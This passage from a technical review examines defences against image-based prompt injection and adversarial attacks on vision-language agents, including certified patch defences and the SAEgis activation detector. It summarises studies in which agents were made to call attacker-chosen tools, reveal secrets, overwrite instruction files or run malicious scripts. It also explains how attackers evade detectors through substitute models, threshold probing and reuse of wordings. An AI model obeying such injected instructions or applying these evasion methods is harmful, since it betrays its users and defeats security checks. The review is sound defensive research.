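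One of their examples shows how an attack can be undetectable in principle. Each natural input contains an encryption key, a bit in plain form, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the decrypted value of the copy, but a classifier learns to read the plain bit instead. An attacker replaces the plain bit with a random one, which makes the classifier wrong half the time. A detector would have to break the encryption to recognise these inputs.

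*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It constructs models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. These results rule out a filter that works for every model, but they do not show that anyone can hide an attack on CLIP this well. They also concern filters with only black-box access to the model, whereas a feature detector reads the model's internal activations.

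### Proving a label by covering the patch

Certified defences against patches make no assumption about what the patch contains, so their guarantees also cover readable text that fits inside the permitted area.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) introduced the first of these defences, but training took so much computation that the method suited only small networks and images. PatchGuard and related methods use networks in which each feature depends on a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. This restricts what the features can represent, and the best such defences labelled only about 55% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Minority Reports, which works with any classifier, covers different parts of the image in turn and raises an alarm if the labels disagree. It can only detect a patch, so an attacker can disable the system by triggering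 constant alarms.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, recover the label as well. The defender chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The method then has two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If all of the doubly masked images have that same minority label, output it. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

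Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a photograph of a ship as a plane. Of four masks, the first covers the patch and gives "ship", the second and third give "plane", and the fourth covers half the patch and gives "bird". Adding any of the other masks to the first still gives "ship", so the method outputs "ship". It rejects "bird" because adding the first mask to the fourth covers the whole patch and gives "ship".

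The guarantee is that no patch of the permitted size can change the output, provided the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. Let m be a mask that covers the patch. With m in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so its label is correct. If all the labels in the first round agree, they must be correct. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks is m, which restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes when m is the first mask. If the correct label is in the majority, every minority label is wrong and fails, so the method outputs the majority label.

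On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The attacker may know everything about the defence and put anything in the patch. The defender must assume a maximum patch size, and the main results allow only one patch. Certification also requires the true label, so the 62.1% applies to a labelled test set, and a user can't certify that a new photograph is safe.

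The certified rate is slightly higher if the defender only wants to detect the patch. *PatchCensor* (2021), a certified detector for transformers, reached a certified rate of 67.1% on ImageNet against 32-by-32-pixel patches, also about 2% of the image, and labelled 81.8% of clean images correctly. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the five-point gap is similar to the modest benefit of detection for small perturbations.

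### When a mask covers the evidence

The masks have to be much larger than the patch. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 70-pixel mask can fully cover a 32-pixel patch over a range of 70 − 32 = 38 positions. Six masks in each direction are therefore enough, or 36 in total, but each hides almost 10% of the image. There are 666 single masks and pairs to check.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows that PatchCleanser needs classifiers that can recognise partly masked images. With two ordinary classifiers, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images. After the classifiers were trained with masked images, these rates rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Without that training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy even on images with real adversarial patches, because the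 classifiers misclassified the masked signs. The certified rates are based on 2,000 test images, each of which required 666 runs of the classifier.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's second round with a denser set of masks that covers every possible patch exactly k times. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, CertMask outputs that label. It needs far fewer runs than PatchCleanser, and its reported certified rates are up to 13.4 points higher. But the rule seems to leave a gap, because an attacker who could get a wrong label on exactly k of the other masked images would create a tie. A guarantee against arbitrary patch content has to cover that case.

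Screenshots would make masking harder. A mask might hide the button an agent needs, so the correct action would change even on a harmless page. In the example above, the first round alone would take 36 model calls per screenshot. An attacker who controls an email or a webpage can fill much more than 2% of the screen with text, which the guarantee does not cover.

### A guarantee for agents that separate perception from decision

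Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, address agents that must obey some of the text they see. For example, a robot should heed a warning about wet paint but ignore an irrelevant instruction in an advertisement. Their defence makes three calls to a VLM. The first lists any text and symbols in the image that might be instructions. The second compares these with the user's request and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, following the visible instruction if the second call judged it helpful and the user's request otherwise.

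This worked well against readable text. In tests with an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o, the most effective attack succeeded 28.67% of the time with no defence and 0.67% with this one. Across seven styles of text attack, the success rate stayed below 6%, while the agent followed at least 80% of the helpful instructions. But copying text out of the image creates a new risk, because the copied words can act as a prompt injection in later calls. Chang and colleagues note this risk for text falsely stating that the user's task is finished.

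They also claim certified robustness against bounded noise through randomised smoothing. This method classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and takes a majority vote. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning label, the result cannot change for any perturbation with a Euclidean size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The defender has to estimate p from a sample. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. If all 10,000 votes agree, p is at least 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, and with σ = 0.5 the certified distance is about 1.6.

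Chang and colleagues' defence uses three calls, each for a different job, so they are not repeated votes. Even three unanimous votes would show only that p is at least 0.1. A certificate requires p to be above 0.5, which would take at least ten votes at the same error rate. The paper's main text refers to supplementary material for the formal argument and gives no noise strength, certified distance or certified success rate.

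The perturbations in their experiments are also too large for this kind of certificate. They change each colour value by up to 16/255, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels they can reach a Euclidean distance of about 24, roughly 15 times the certified distance in the example. A vote on whether an instruction is helpful might not protect the plan either, because the third call can still receive the attacked image.

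In tests, the three-call defence worked much less well against noise than against text. With full access to the VLM, the attacker made an undefended agent based on Qwen2.5-VL follow misleading goals in 85% to 94% of cases. The defence reduced this to between 34% and 56%, whereas compressing the image as a JPEG reduced it to between 3% and 8%. Chang and colleagues see it as a strength of their defence that the agent still followed most helpful instructions, but in this test those instructions were also hidden in optimised noise, and it is not clear that an agent should obey them.

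Chang and colleagues argue that an attack is harder because it must deceive perception and judgement at the same time. But all three calls use the same VLM, and an attacker with its weights could optimise against them together, as Carlini and Wagner did with a classifier and its detector. Even the 34% to 56% comes from tests in which the noise targeted only the undefended agent.

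## Image attacks on deployed agents and what their attackers can see

Most of the attacks that broke feature detectors required the model's weights. Someone attacking a commercial agent usually lacks them and controls only one picture, advertisement or message that the agent will read. At best, they can also watch how the agent responds. But they may be able to try hundreds of times, and they can practise on open models that resemble the target.

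### Readable text against closed models

*AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who, like a dishonest seller, can change the pictures in their own listing but not the rest of the site. The tests used simulated classified-ad, shopping and forum sites and 77 attack goals, such as making the agent report a wrong price or email address, post a comment, or add an item to the shopping cart.

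The attack places text in a picture and refines the text in two loops. One loop adjusts the text's position and appearance, using captioning models as stand-ins for the target. It rewards pictures whose captions repeat the injected text and penalises visible changes. The other runs the agent on the page, scores its actions and has a language model rewrite the text, up to 20 times.

The attack succeeded on 45% of tasks against GPT-4o and 31% against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the five closed models, when the attacker could change only images. These rates rose to 68% and 52% when the attacker could also change the text description of the page that the agent receives. The figures are strict because a prompt had to work in all three trials to count as successful, but the models are now old.

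*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) attacked newer models and set harder goals. Each of its 100 tasks paired a scanned document with an ordinary question about it, and the attacker could add one line of text to the document. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded only if the model called a particular tool with exactly the right arguments, in the format that makes the software execute the call. In another, the model had to reveal a fact about the user that its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told it to keep secret.

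Earlier injections usually tried to replace the user's task. Chen and colleagues instead asked the model to begin its answer with certain words, so that it could comply and still answer the user's question. If the first version failed, a language model rewrote the line in up to 50 rounds of 32 versions each, or 1,600 queries. Another model scored each response from 1 to 10.

The table shows the percentage of tool-call tasks on which the attack succeeded. The library is a set of 32 wordings drawn from earlier successes.

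| Version of the attack | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | InternVL3.5-38B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0 | 24 | 18 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Requested opening words | 41 | 78 | 32 | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| With the library | 82 | 85 | 75 | 51 | 6 | 6 |
| After the full search | 100 | 96 | 85 | 85 | 47 | 47 |

The private facts were easier to obtain, with success rates between 82% and 100%. With fixed wordings alone, tool-call attacks would have succeeded at most 9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These models looked vulnerable only after a long search. Successful attacks took a median of 17 rounds against Opus 4.7 and 12 against GPT-5.5, or up to 544 and 384 queries, compared with a single round against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

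These rates may not carry over to computer-use agents, which usually receive screenshots as tool output. Chen and colleagues supplied each image as part of the user's message. They expect the attack to work less well when the image arrives as tool output, because developers train models to give such content less authority.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to chat channels. The attacker posts in the channel and tries to make the agent overwrite an instruction file that it loads every time it starts. OpenClaw's prompts include a warning not to obey outside content. Text-only messages never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an optimised image raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. When one such image was sent with a message to a real OpenClaw agent, the agent downloaded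 and ran a malicious script.

Detection depends partly on how visible the text has to be. When Chen and colleagues made the line very faint, tool-call success fell from 47% to zero against both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% against Gemini. Attacks on the two more resistant models therefore needed text that a person could read, which a vision encoder should represent much like any other printed text. Faint text is a more promising target for a feature detector, at least for models that still follow it. Li and colleagues' attack also needed fairly conspicuous text to reach a high success rate.

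### Perturbations disturb more than they control

Pixel perturbations did far worse against the same models. Chen and colleagues tried two published methods that build perturbations on CLIP models. One never succeeded, and the other succeeded on at most 10% of the tasks for any model. They then built a stronger attack using three small open VLMs, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. It also never succeeded, even against larger models from the same families as those three. A tool call must be exact, because one wrong character can stop the software from executing it.

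The comparison in *AgentTypo* helps explain the difference. An older attack that uses CLIP to compute its perturbations succeeded on 23% of all tasks against GPT-4o, but on none that required the agent to give a particular email address. Readable text succeeded on those tasks 65% of the time. A perturbation can push a model towards the wrong colour or object, but is poor at conveying an exact string.

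*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes CrossInject, an attack that combines an image perturbation with text. An image generator first makes a picture of the malicious instruction, for example a person editing a document. The attacker then perturbs the user's photograph until four open encoders, three from the CLIP family and one from the similar SigLIP family, give it features like those of the generated picture. The attacker also adds an optimised string to the user's command and plants the instruction in a document or webpage that the agent reads. The optimisation requires no queries to the target.

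CrossInject targeted a recipe agent and a poetry agent, each built on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. It made them perform unrelated tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, between 8% and 97% of the time. An earlier attack that changed only the image never succeeded. In the sentiment tests with a planted document, CrossInject succeeded 72% of the time on average without the image perturbation and 90% with it.

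So the image helped, but most of the attack's success came from the text. The attack also assumes that the attacker can edit the user's command, which someone who only controls a webpage cannot do. In a test with a small self-driving vehicle, the attacker's instruction was the user's command. CrossInject made the vehicle ignore a stop sign in nine of ten runs, compared with four when the attacker used the instruction alone.

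Published success rates for perturbations can be much higher than this. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that rates of 60% to 80% may count any disturbance of the model's answer, whether or not the answer contains what the attacker wanted. To measure the two separately, they made 21 universal images, one for each combination of seven target phrases and three groups of open VLMs. They optimised each image to produce its phrase whatever the user asked. A second network then turned the images into faint noise and added it to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four small VLMs, with and without the noise.

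By a simple measure of text similarity, the noise changed the answer substantially in 66.4% of the pairs. A language model judge found something related to the target phrase in only 50 pairs (0.76%). Most of these were loose matches, such as a description of advertisements when the attacker wanted a sales pitch. Two answers (0.03%) contained the phrase itself. In both cases, the phrase was a web address and the image was a screenshot.

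The noise never changed the answers of BLIP-2, one of the four models. BLIP-2 compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, which may filter out the noise, though Liu and Lao did not isolate the cause. For the other three models, the noise changed 99.5% of the answers and left some trace of the phrase in 1.1%.

A detector's recall on perturbed images is informative only if the attacks work against the model it protects. Suppose the answers from those three models had come from 4,410 different images. A detector that missed only the 50 images whose answers showed any trace of the target would have a recall of 98.9% but stop none of the attacks that mattered.

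The low injection rate is not an upper limit for perturbation attacks. Liu and Lao attribute it partly to the network that converts the images into noise, which tends to preserve the general theme of a phrase but not its wording. They did not test the original universal images without this step. The trained patches in AgentHijack did make agents execute exact commands. Still, when Liu and Lao tried their most successful image on GPT-4o in a single trial, the model described the distortion, read the underlying screenshot correctly and did not output the web address.

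### Pictures given to coding assistants

An image can also carry instructions past a defence that inspects only text. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. The attacker proposes a change to a software project, and the change includes a picture containing instructions. Another file refers to the picture, and it is the kind of file coding agents read to learn a project's conventions. An agent that later works on the project opens the picture and follows the instructions.

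The team turned to images because plain text had failed. AI code reviewers immediately flagged a version with a written instruction to leak the project's secret keys, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. The version that evaded them has a harmless-looking text file that asks the agent to derive a value from the picture.

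The security company DeepKeep demonstrated a related attack, InkJect, in the same month. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that an instruction invisible to people made a model create an extra administrator account.

InkJect hides text in a picture that looks empty, so a feature detector can look for a mismatch between what people see and what the encoder represents. In Ghostcommit, much of the danger comes from the file that sends the agent to the picture. Software projects contain many legitimate diagrams and screenshots with instructions in them, so a detector that scores only the picture lacks the information that makes the picture suspicious.

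### Defences and developers' figures

None of the three studies of agents tested a detector that reads a vision encoder's features. They tested other defences, but only against attacks designed without those defences in mind.

Li and colleagues used a small captioning model to check each picture for prompts and blocked any picture that contained one. This reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 68% to 21%, but slowed the agent considerably on pages with many pictures. They give no false-positive rate, which matters because shop pictures often contain slogans telling customers to do something.

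Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences against their tool-call images, with very uneven results. Telling the model to call tools only at the user's request cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 18% on Gemini, but only from 47% to 46% on GPT-5.5. Blurring the image by shrinking and re-enlarging it worked better on GPT-5.5, where the success rate was 4%, than on Gemini, where it was 57%. The most consistent defence transcribed the text in the image and gave the transcript to the model with warnings around it. This lowered the success rate to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini. Wang and colleagues found that blurring reduced CrossInject's success rate by less than three percentage points on average, as expected for an attack that relies mainly on text.

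Developers' figures depend just as much on the choice of attacks. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5, and none succeeded. The safeguards included input probes, which are usually small classifiers that read a model's activations. The security researcher wunderwuzzi then designed an attack for this system that ran malicious code in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). Anthropic responded that the behaviour is as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). The attack came from a webpage that the user had asked the agent to summarise, so the results do not measure the risk from images.

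Even without the second attack, zero successes in 720 attempts would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten attempts at each scenario tend to turn out alike. If all 720 attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts at each scenario always turned out the same, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

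### What each attempt reveals

Suppose a detector protects an agent, and an attacker can submit images and observe the outcome. If an image is blocked, the attacker learns only that it scored above the threshold, but this information accumulates over repeated attempts. Starting with one blocked image and one accepted image, the attacker can test the image halfway between them, then keep halving the interval between the closest blocked and accepted images. Ten tests locate a point where the score crosses the threshold to within about a thousandth of the distance between the original two images. Karkar and colleagues' decision-only attacker also used only the detector's alarms.

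A detector that explains its alarms reveals much more to an attacker. For example, a language model used SnapGuard's reports to revise attack pages. Explanations based on readable features could similarly help an attacker who sees them. Developers could show these explanations only to their own security staff.

An attempt that passes the detector but does not control the agent still helps the attacker, who can keep the image's appearance and change the wording. The agent's response may also show how close the attack came. In Chen and colleagues' search, the judge distinguishes between no tool call, a call to the wrong tool and a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments, so the search can make progress long before it succeeds.

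Hiding why an attack failed would make the attacker's search harder. If the system silently removed a suspicious image and continued with the user's task, the attacker might be unable to tell whether the detector had blocked the image or the model had ignored it. But users would not learn of the attack, and a false alarm would remove an image the agent needed.

Attackers can reuse what worked in earlier attacks. In AgentTypo, a language model compares each successful wording with the failed version just before it and stores the difference as a general strategy. Later attacks draw on these strategies and on similar successful examples. The library in *Repeat-After-Me* serves the same purpose, and it raised tool-call success against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32% to 75% without any search on the new document.

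Reuse also lets an attacker do most of the work away from the victim. Optimised lines that Chen and colleagues moved to other documents with other questions still succeeded on 30% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 56% against Gemini, down from 47% and 85%. Images optimised against Opus 4.7 succeeded on 20% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini, although the search never queried either model. An attacker can therefore practise on a model through an ordinary account and show the victim's agent only the finished image. That model's provider could look for long series of nearly identical images, but the victim would not see such a series.

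### When the attacker has the encoder

Closed systems become partly transparent if they use a vision encoder that anyone can download. Write E(x) for the encoder's features for image x, L for the rest of the model and s for the detector's scoring rule. The attacker needs an image for which

L(E(x)) produces the wanted action, and s(E(x)) ≤ τ.

If the encoder is public, the attacker can privately compute E(x) and its gradients for any image. They still lack L, the detector's parameters and the threshold τ. But they can collect clean images, train a substitute detector on the same features and use it to discard images that would probably raise an alarm. They can also try to copy the features of a harmless image, which doesn't require knowing s.

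Suppose that one candidate image in 20 passes the detector, and that one in 50 of those controls the agent. An attacker who submits candidates at random needs 1,000 attempts on average and sets off 950 alarms. Suppose instead that the attacker first filters the candidates with a substitute detector, and that 80% of the images it accepts also pass the real one. If filtering does not affect how well the images control the agent, the average falls to about 63 attempts, with 12 or 13 alarms. The detector then gives much less warning of an attack, even though the attacker can see no more of the language model than before.

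This would not make the closed model easy to control. The perturbations that Chen and colleagues built on open models never produced an exact tool call. That experiment does not quite test shared encoders, though, because a small model and a large one in the same family need not have the same encoder. Evading a detector is also less demanding than dictating a command, since the attacker only has to bring one number below a threshold. Transferred perturbations could therefore fail to control a model and still evade a detector. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

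It is hard to know how often the situation arises. A company that builds a product on an open VLM uses a public encoder unless it trains the encoder further, in which case the public copy is only an approximation. Many open VLMs share encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families. Developers of closed models generally do not disclose which encoder they use. Attacks on one copy of Metzen's detector usually fooled another, but both copies were attached to the same classifier, so that result is weak evidence of how much changing the encoder would help.

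### How retries add up

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate that seems acceptable for a single attempt can therefore be too high for an agent that attackers can attack repeatedly.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and measured success rates rise more slowly than independence would predict. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, a rate that about eight independent attempts would have reached. In AgentTypo, success against GPT-4o rose from about 32% with five steps to 69% with 25, where independence would predict 85%. Against Opus 4.7, an attack succeeded on 4% of tool-call tasks at the first try and on only 47% after an adaptive search of up to 1,600 queries, while 100 independent attempts would have reached 98%.

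The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and fail on others almost whatever the attacker tries. In the extreme case, attacks always work on one page in a hundred and never on the rest, so the average success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker retries on a given page. This helps a user whose agent visits a resistant page, but it helps less against an attacker who can choose the page, because they will look for the one that works.

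Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the chance of success may rise as the search goes on. A detector with no randomness gives the same image the same score every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help, but an attacker can show one successful image to many agents. If each of 100 users' agents has a 1% chance of obeying the image, one will obey it on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

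A detector lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. If an undetected attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the detector catches 90% of attempts, regardless of whether they would have succeeded, the success rate per attempt falls to 0.1%. The attacker then needs about 1,000 independent attempts for the same 63% chance of success, and sets off about 900 alarms. If the system locks the attacker out at the third alarm, the chance of success before then is about 0.3%.

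The lockout helps far more than one would expect from the recall figure alone, but only if the system can recognise that the attempts come from the same person. This is feasible for messages from one account in a chat channel but much harder for advertisements or webpages, whose owners can return under another name. An attacker with a good substitute detector would also raise fewer alarms, and so could make more attempts before being locked out.

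## SAEgis: sparse autoencoder features as an attack detector

SAEgis, published in May 2026, uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for attacks in the features of a public encoder. Its developers describe it as the first plug-in detector of adversarial images for vision-language models to use an SAE. They tested it in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which anyone can download, so an attacker already has the model and lacks at most the SAEs, the choice of units and the threshold.

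### From active units to an alarm

SAEgis trains SAEs at three points in the model: the first block of the vision encoder, the eleventh block, and the end of the projection layer. Each SAE has 32,768 units, 16 times the width of the vectors that leave the projection layer, and keeps only the 64 largest activations for each vector. Training uses the ordinary reconstruction objective and needs no attacked images.

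Choosing which units to watch does need them. For each unit i, SAEgis computes a feature score fᵢ(x), which measures how active the unit is across image x. The unit's attack score is a difference of means,

aᵢ = (mean of fᵢ over attacked images) − (mean of fᵢ over clean images),

and SAEgis selects the 256 units with the highest attack scores. For a new image with T vectors, it counts the selected units that are active in each vector and averages the counts:

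n(x) = (1/T) · Σ nₜ(x),

where nₜ(x) is the count for vector t. The developers set the threshold on separate clean images, for a false-positive rate of 2%. The ensemble version averages the scores from the three layers.

Suppose a dictionary has four units, with mean feature scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on attacked images and 0.1, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.1 on clean ones. Their attack scores are the differences, 0.5, 0.05, 0.35 and 0, so a detector that uses two units selects the first and third. If a new image has four vectors with 2, 1, 0 and 1 of these selected units active, then n(x), the average count per vector, is 1. In the full system, 256 units picked at random would give an average count of 0.5, because each vector activates 64 of the 32,768 units.

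SAEgis selects units that respond more to attacked images, regardless of what those units mean. AmI, an earlier detector built on human-readable neurons, started from facial features such as noses and eyes. The SAEgis paper mostly analyzes which of the selected units recur across datasets and attacks. An SAE may still help someone investigate an alarm, but detection doesn't depend on its features being readable.

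Flagging images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, a more obvious way to use it, hardly separated attacked images from clean ones. The autoencoder can apparently reconstruct the activations from attacked images about as well as any others, and these activations differ mainly in which dictionary entries they use.

### Photographs, medical images and a shifting threshold

The evaluation of SAEgis used photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, images from the LLaVA dataset, and medical images. The attacks came from three published methods, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. These methods optimise an image on open models so that it might also fool a closed one. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

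The SAEgis paper compared its detector with detectors that read the raw ("dense") activations without an SAE, and with PIP, which uses the model's attention patterns while it answers an irrelevant question. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). The false-positive rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall. "New images" means that the developers built the detector on photographs and tested it on medical images, or the reverse.

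| Detector | F1, same kind of images | F1, new images | Recall, new images | False-positive rate, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | 92.5% | 59% |
| Dense, ensemble | 98.0 | 82.2 | 99.9% | 47% |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 70.4% | 2% |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | 85.3% | 8% |
| SAEgis, ensemble | 97.3 | 94.4 | 96.2% | 8% |

On familiar kinds of images, the SAE has no advantage, and the dense ensemble does slightly better. The case for SAEgis depends on the new images, where its ensemble leads by 12 points.

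That lead comes entirely from the dense ensemble's false alarms. The ensemble caught nearly every attack on new images, but it also flagged almost half of the clean ones. With a threshold from medical images, it flagged at least 95 of 100 clean LLaVA images in two of the three tests. Clean images of a new kind score higher, so the old threshold no longer fits. A defender who knows where the agent will work can collect clean images from there and reset the threshold without any new attacks. F1 at a fixed threshold doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after a reset, so the result may show that SAE counts are easier to calibrate rather than better at recognising attacks.

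SAEgis has the same problem in a milder form. Its false-positive rate on new images averaged 8%, four times the target, and ranged from 1% to 22% across individual tests. The highest rate came from a detector built on medical images and FOA-Attack, which flagged 22 of 100 clean competition photographs. Nobody has published this rate for screenshots, which differ from photographs at least as much as medical scans do.

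### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

The developers also selected the units with SSA-CWA and then tested the detectors on the other two attacks. The two ensembles performed about equally, with an average F1 of about 97 for SAEgis and 98 for the dense version. Single layers did much worse. On the competition photographs, the projection layer alone caught 35% of the M-Attack images, compared with 91% for the first block of the encoder. A dense detector that used one layer caught 4%.

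The SAEgis paper suggests that attacks leave similar traces in fine textures and edges, which the first block represents, but shift the image's overall meaning in different ways. The overlap between selected units supports this. The three attacks shared many of their 256 units in the first block, but SSA-CWA shared fewer with the other two in deeper layers.

M-Attack and FOA-Attack were similar throughout, and their selected units in the first block were almost identical. The test therefore covers roughly one change of attack, in one direction. It also relies on texture-level traces, and an attacker has some freedom to choose a perturbation's texture.

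Averaging scores across layers helps even when each layer is a weak detector. For medical images under M-Attack, the eleventh block alone caught 56% of attacks and the projection layer 30%, but the two together caught 88%. This can happen when clean images that score unusually high in one layer score normally in the other, because averaging then narrows the spread of clean scores and allows a lower threshold. Averaging improves detection of oblivious attacks, but these results don't show how much it would hinder an adaptive attacker, who can lower all three scores at once.

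SAEgis needs few examples of an attack. With 800 clean images and 10 attacked ones, a detector built on medical images reached an F1 of about 80 on photographs. A defender could therefore update it soon after seeing a new attack. An attacker who obtained or guessed those ten examples could build a similar detector to practise against. If the same units recur across attacks, the attacker might be able to build one using their own attacks instead.

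### Attacks nobody has tried on it

The developers report no attack optimised against SAEgis and no typographic attack. An adaptive attacker would have to keep the average count low while still changing what the model perceives. The selected units make up less than 1% of each dictionary. They are the ones that three existing attack methods activate, and those methods had no reason to avoid them. The results don't rule out a perturbation that works through some of the other 32,512 units, though any perturbation strong enough to fool the encoder may have to activate the selected ones. Only an adaptive attack would settle this, and Tramèr's theorem on detection and robust classification is a reason to expect one to succeed, at least for small perturbations of photographs.

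The jumps in the TopK rule don't necessarily stop an attacker either. Li and colleagues attacked SAEs in language models by computing gradients from the unit values before the sparsity step, and used the actual set of active units only to choose among the resulting candidates.

Averaging over the whole image also dilutes the evidence from patches. A patch that accounts for 25 of an image's 1,024 vectors could raise n(x) by at most 25 × 64/1,024, or about 1.6, and only if every active unit in those vectors were selected. If the patch activated ten extra selected units per vector, n(x) would rise by 0.24. The real effect may be larger because attention can spread the disturbance to other vectors, particularly in deeper layers.

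A defender could score each region separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi et al., 2025) trained an SAE with 49,152 units on CLIP's individual patch vectors and used it to locate concepts within a picture, such as a dog's nose. But every region adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of 40 regions had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, 55% of clean images would set off at least one alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate at 2% per image, the defender would have to lower it to about 0.05% per region, and the higher threshold would miss more attacks.

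The test sets are small, so even the results for oblivious attacks are imprecise. If a detector catches 97 of 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 91% to 99%. If it flags 2 of 100 clean images, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The averages in the table combine several tests, but many of those tests probably share the same clean images.

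Nobody seems to have published a replication of SAEgis or an attack on it by early December 2026. The nearest later proposal, *Detect and Suppress* (2026), also works on a model's internals, but it defends against adversarial patches in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

### One real attack in 207 alarms

Half of the images in each SAEgis test are attacks, a far higher share than an agent would meet. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is an attack, that the detector catches 97% of attacks, and that it flags 2% of clean images. Among 10,000 images, it flags 0.97 attacks on average and 0.02 × 9,999 ≈ 200 clean images. The share of flags that are real is

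0.97 / (0.97 + 199.98) ≈ 1/207.

The same detector has 98% precision on a balanced test set. The ensemble averages 96.2% recall and a 7.8% false-positive rate on new images, as the next table shows.

| Share of images that are attacks | Real flags at 2% false positives | Real flags at 7.8% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

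Raising recall from 97% to 100% would only improve the share of flags that are real attacks from 1 in 207 to 1 in 201. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this standard, a developer would have to test about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm, 300 times as many as in one of the SAEgis test sets.

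Whether 200 false alarms per 10,000 images are tolerable depends on what an alarm does. If it stops the agent and asks the user, people will soon learn to click through. If it only sends the image to a slower and more accurate check, rechecking 2% of images adds little work. Suppose the second check had the error rates of OpenAI's Operator monitor (99% recall and 0.34% false positives) and made its mistakes independently of the first detector. Nearly 60% of the images flagged by both would then be real attacks. Real detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The combination would miss slightly more attacks than either check alone.

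A defender can raise the base rate of attacks by scoring only images from untrusted sources. If one in 100 pictures posted by strangers is an attack, a third of the flagged pictures are attacks. Filtering by source works less well for screenshots, which mix trusted and untrusted content.

### Do sparse features hold still under attack?

An activation count is only as reliable as the units it counts, and the most direct evidence on this comes from language models. Li and colleagues changed a single token in short texts, mostly of 5 to 30 tokens, and measured how the active SAE units changed. Their main measure is the overlap

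|I(z) ∩ I(z′)| / k,

where I(z) and I(z′) are the sets of the k most active units before and after the change. If ten units are active and three of them remain in the set, the overlap is 30%.

One adversarial token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. Another version of the attack, designed to imitate an unrelated text, nearly doubled the overlap with that text. Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual units on or off. They succeeded with more than 60% of units overall, and with about 90% when switching them off, which is what an attacker would want to do to SAEgis. They failed mainly with units that had the lowest activity to begin with, many of which probably never respond to anything.

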